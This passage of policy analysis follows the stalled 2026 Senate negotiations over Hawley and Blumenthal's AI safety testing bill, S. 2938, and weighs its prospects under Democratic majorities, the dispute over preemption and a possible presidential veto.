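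By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both ruled out committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had a narrower bill requiring a "kill switch" under companies' control, thought an AI bill would probably be impossible even then (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

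Democrats tried to bypass the committee. On September 29, a year after Hawley introduced S. 2938, Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass the Democrats' bill for an AI Safety Board, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His objection shows that he was unwilling to let the Democrats' version pass while his own negotiations were stuck, but not how many senators would have voted for it.

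The Senate then left for the election. There is no public record of a committee vote on S. 2938 since then, and the bill expires on January 3, 2027.

### What Democratic majorities would change

Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce their bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027. If Democrats held majorities in both chambers, one of them would control the Senate's floor time and another would chair the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell, the senior Democrat, would be next in line. She called in September for federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards", and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she released her own framework on catastrophic AI risks in October. A markup of some testing bill would therefore be much more likely than it was under Cruz.

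A new chair might not choose S. 2938, because it would compete with Cantwell's framework, Warner's bill and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and new chairs usually prefer to start from their own text. Its advantage is that Hawley, a Republican, has spent a year arguing for it. A narrow Democratic majority would still need Republican votes to end debate, and few of the party's own proposals have a comparable Republican advocate. In the House, Ted Lieu of California has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which might also take up the idea.

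Preemption would be the hardest part to negotiate. Many Democrats oppose it, while many Republicans and companies have little reason to accept federal testing without it. Cantwell has left some room for a deal, since she objects specifically to accepting preemption in exchange for a weak standard.

President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, could veto a testing bill, and supporters would need far more Republicans to override him than have backed compulsory testing so far. Their best chance may be to attach the testing program to the annual defense bill, as Congress did with the limits on investment in Chinese AI. Trump would then have to accept the testing or veto the whole defense bill.
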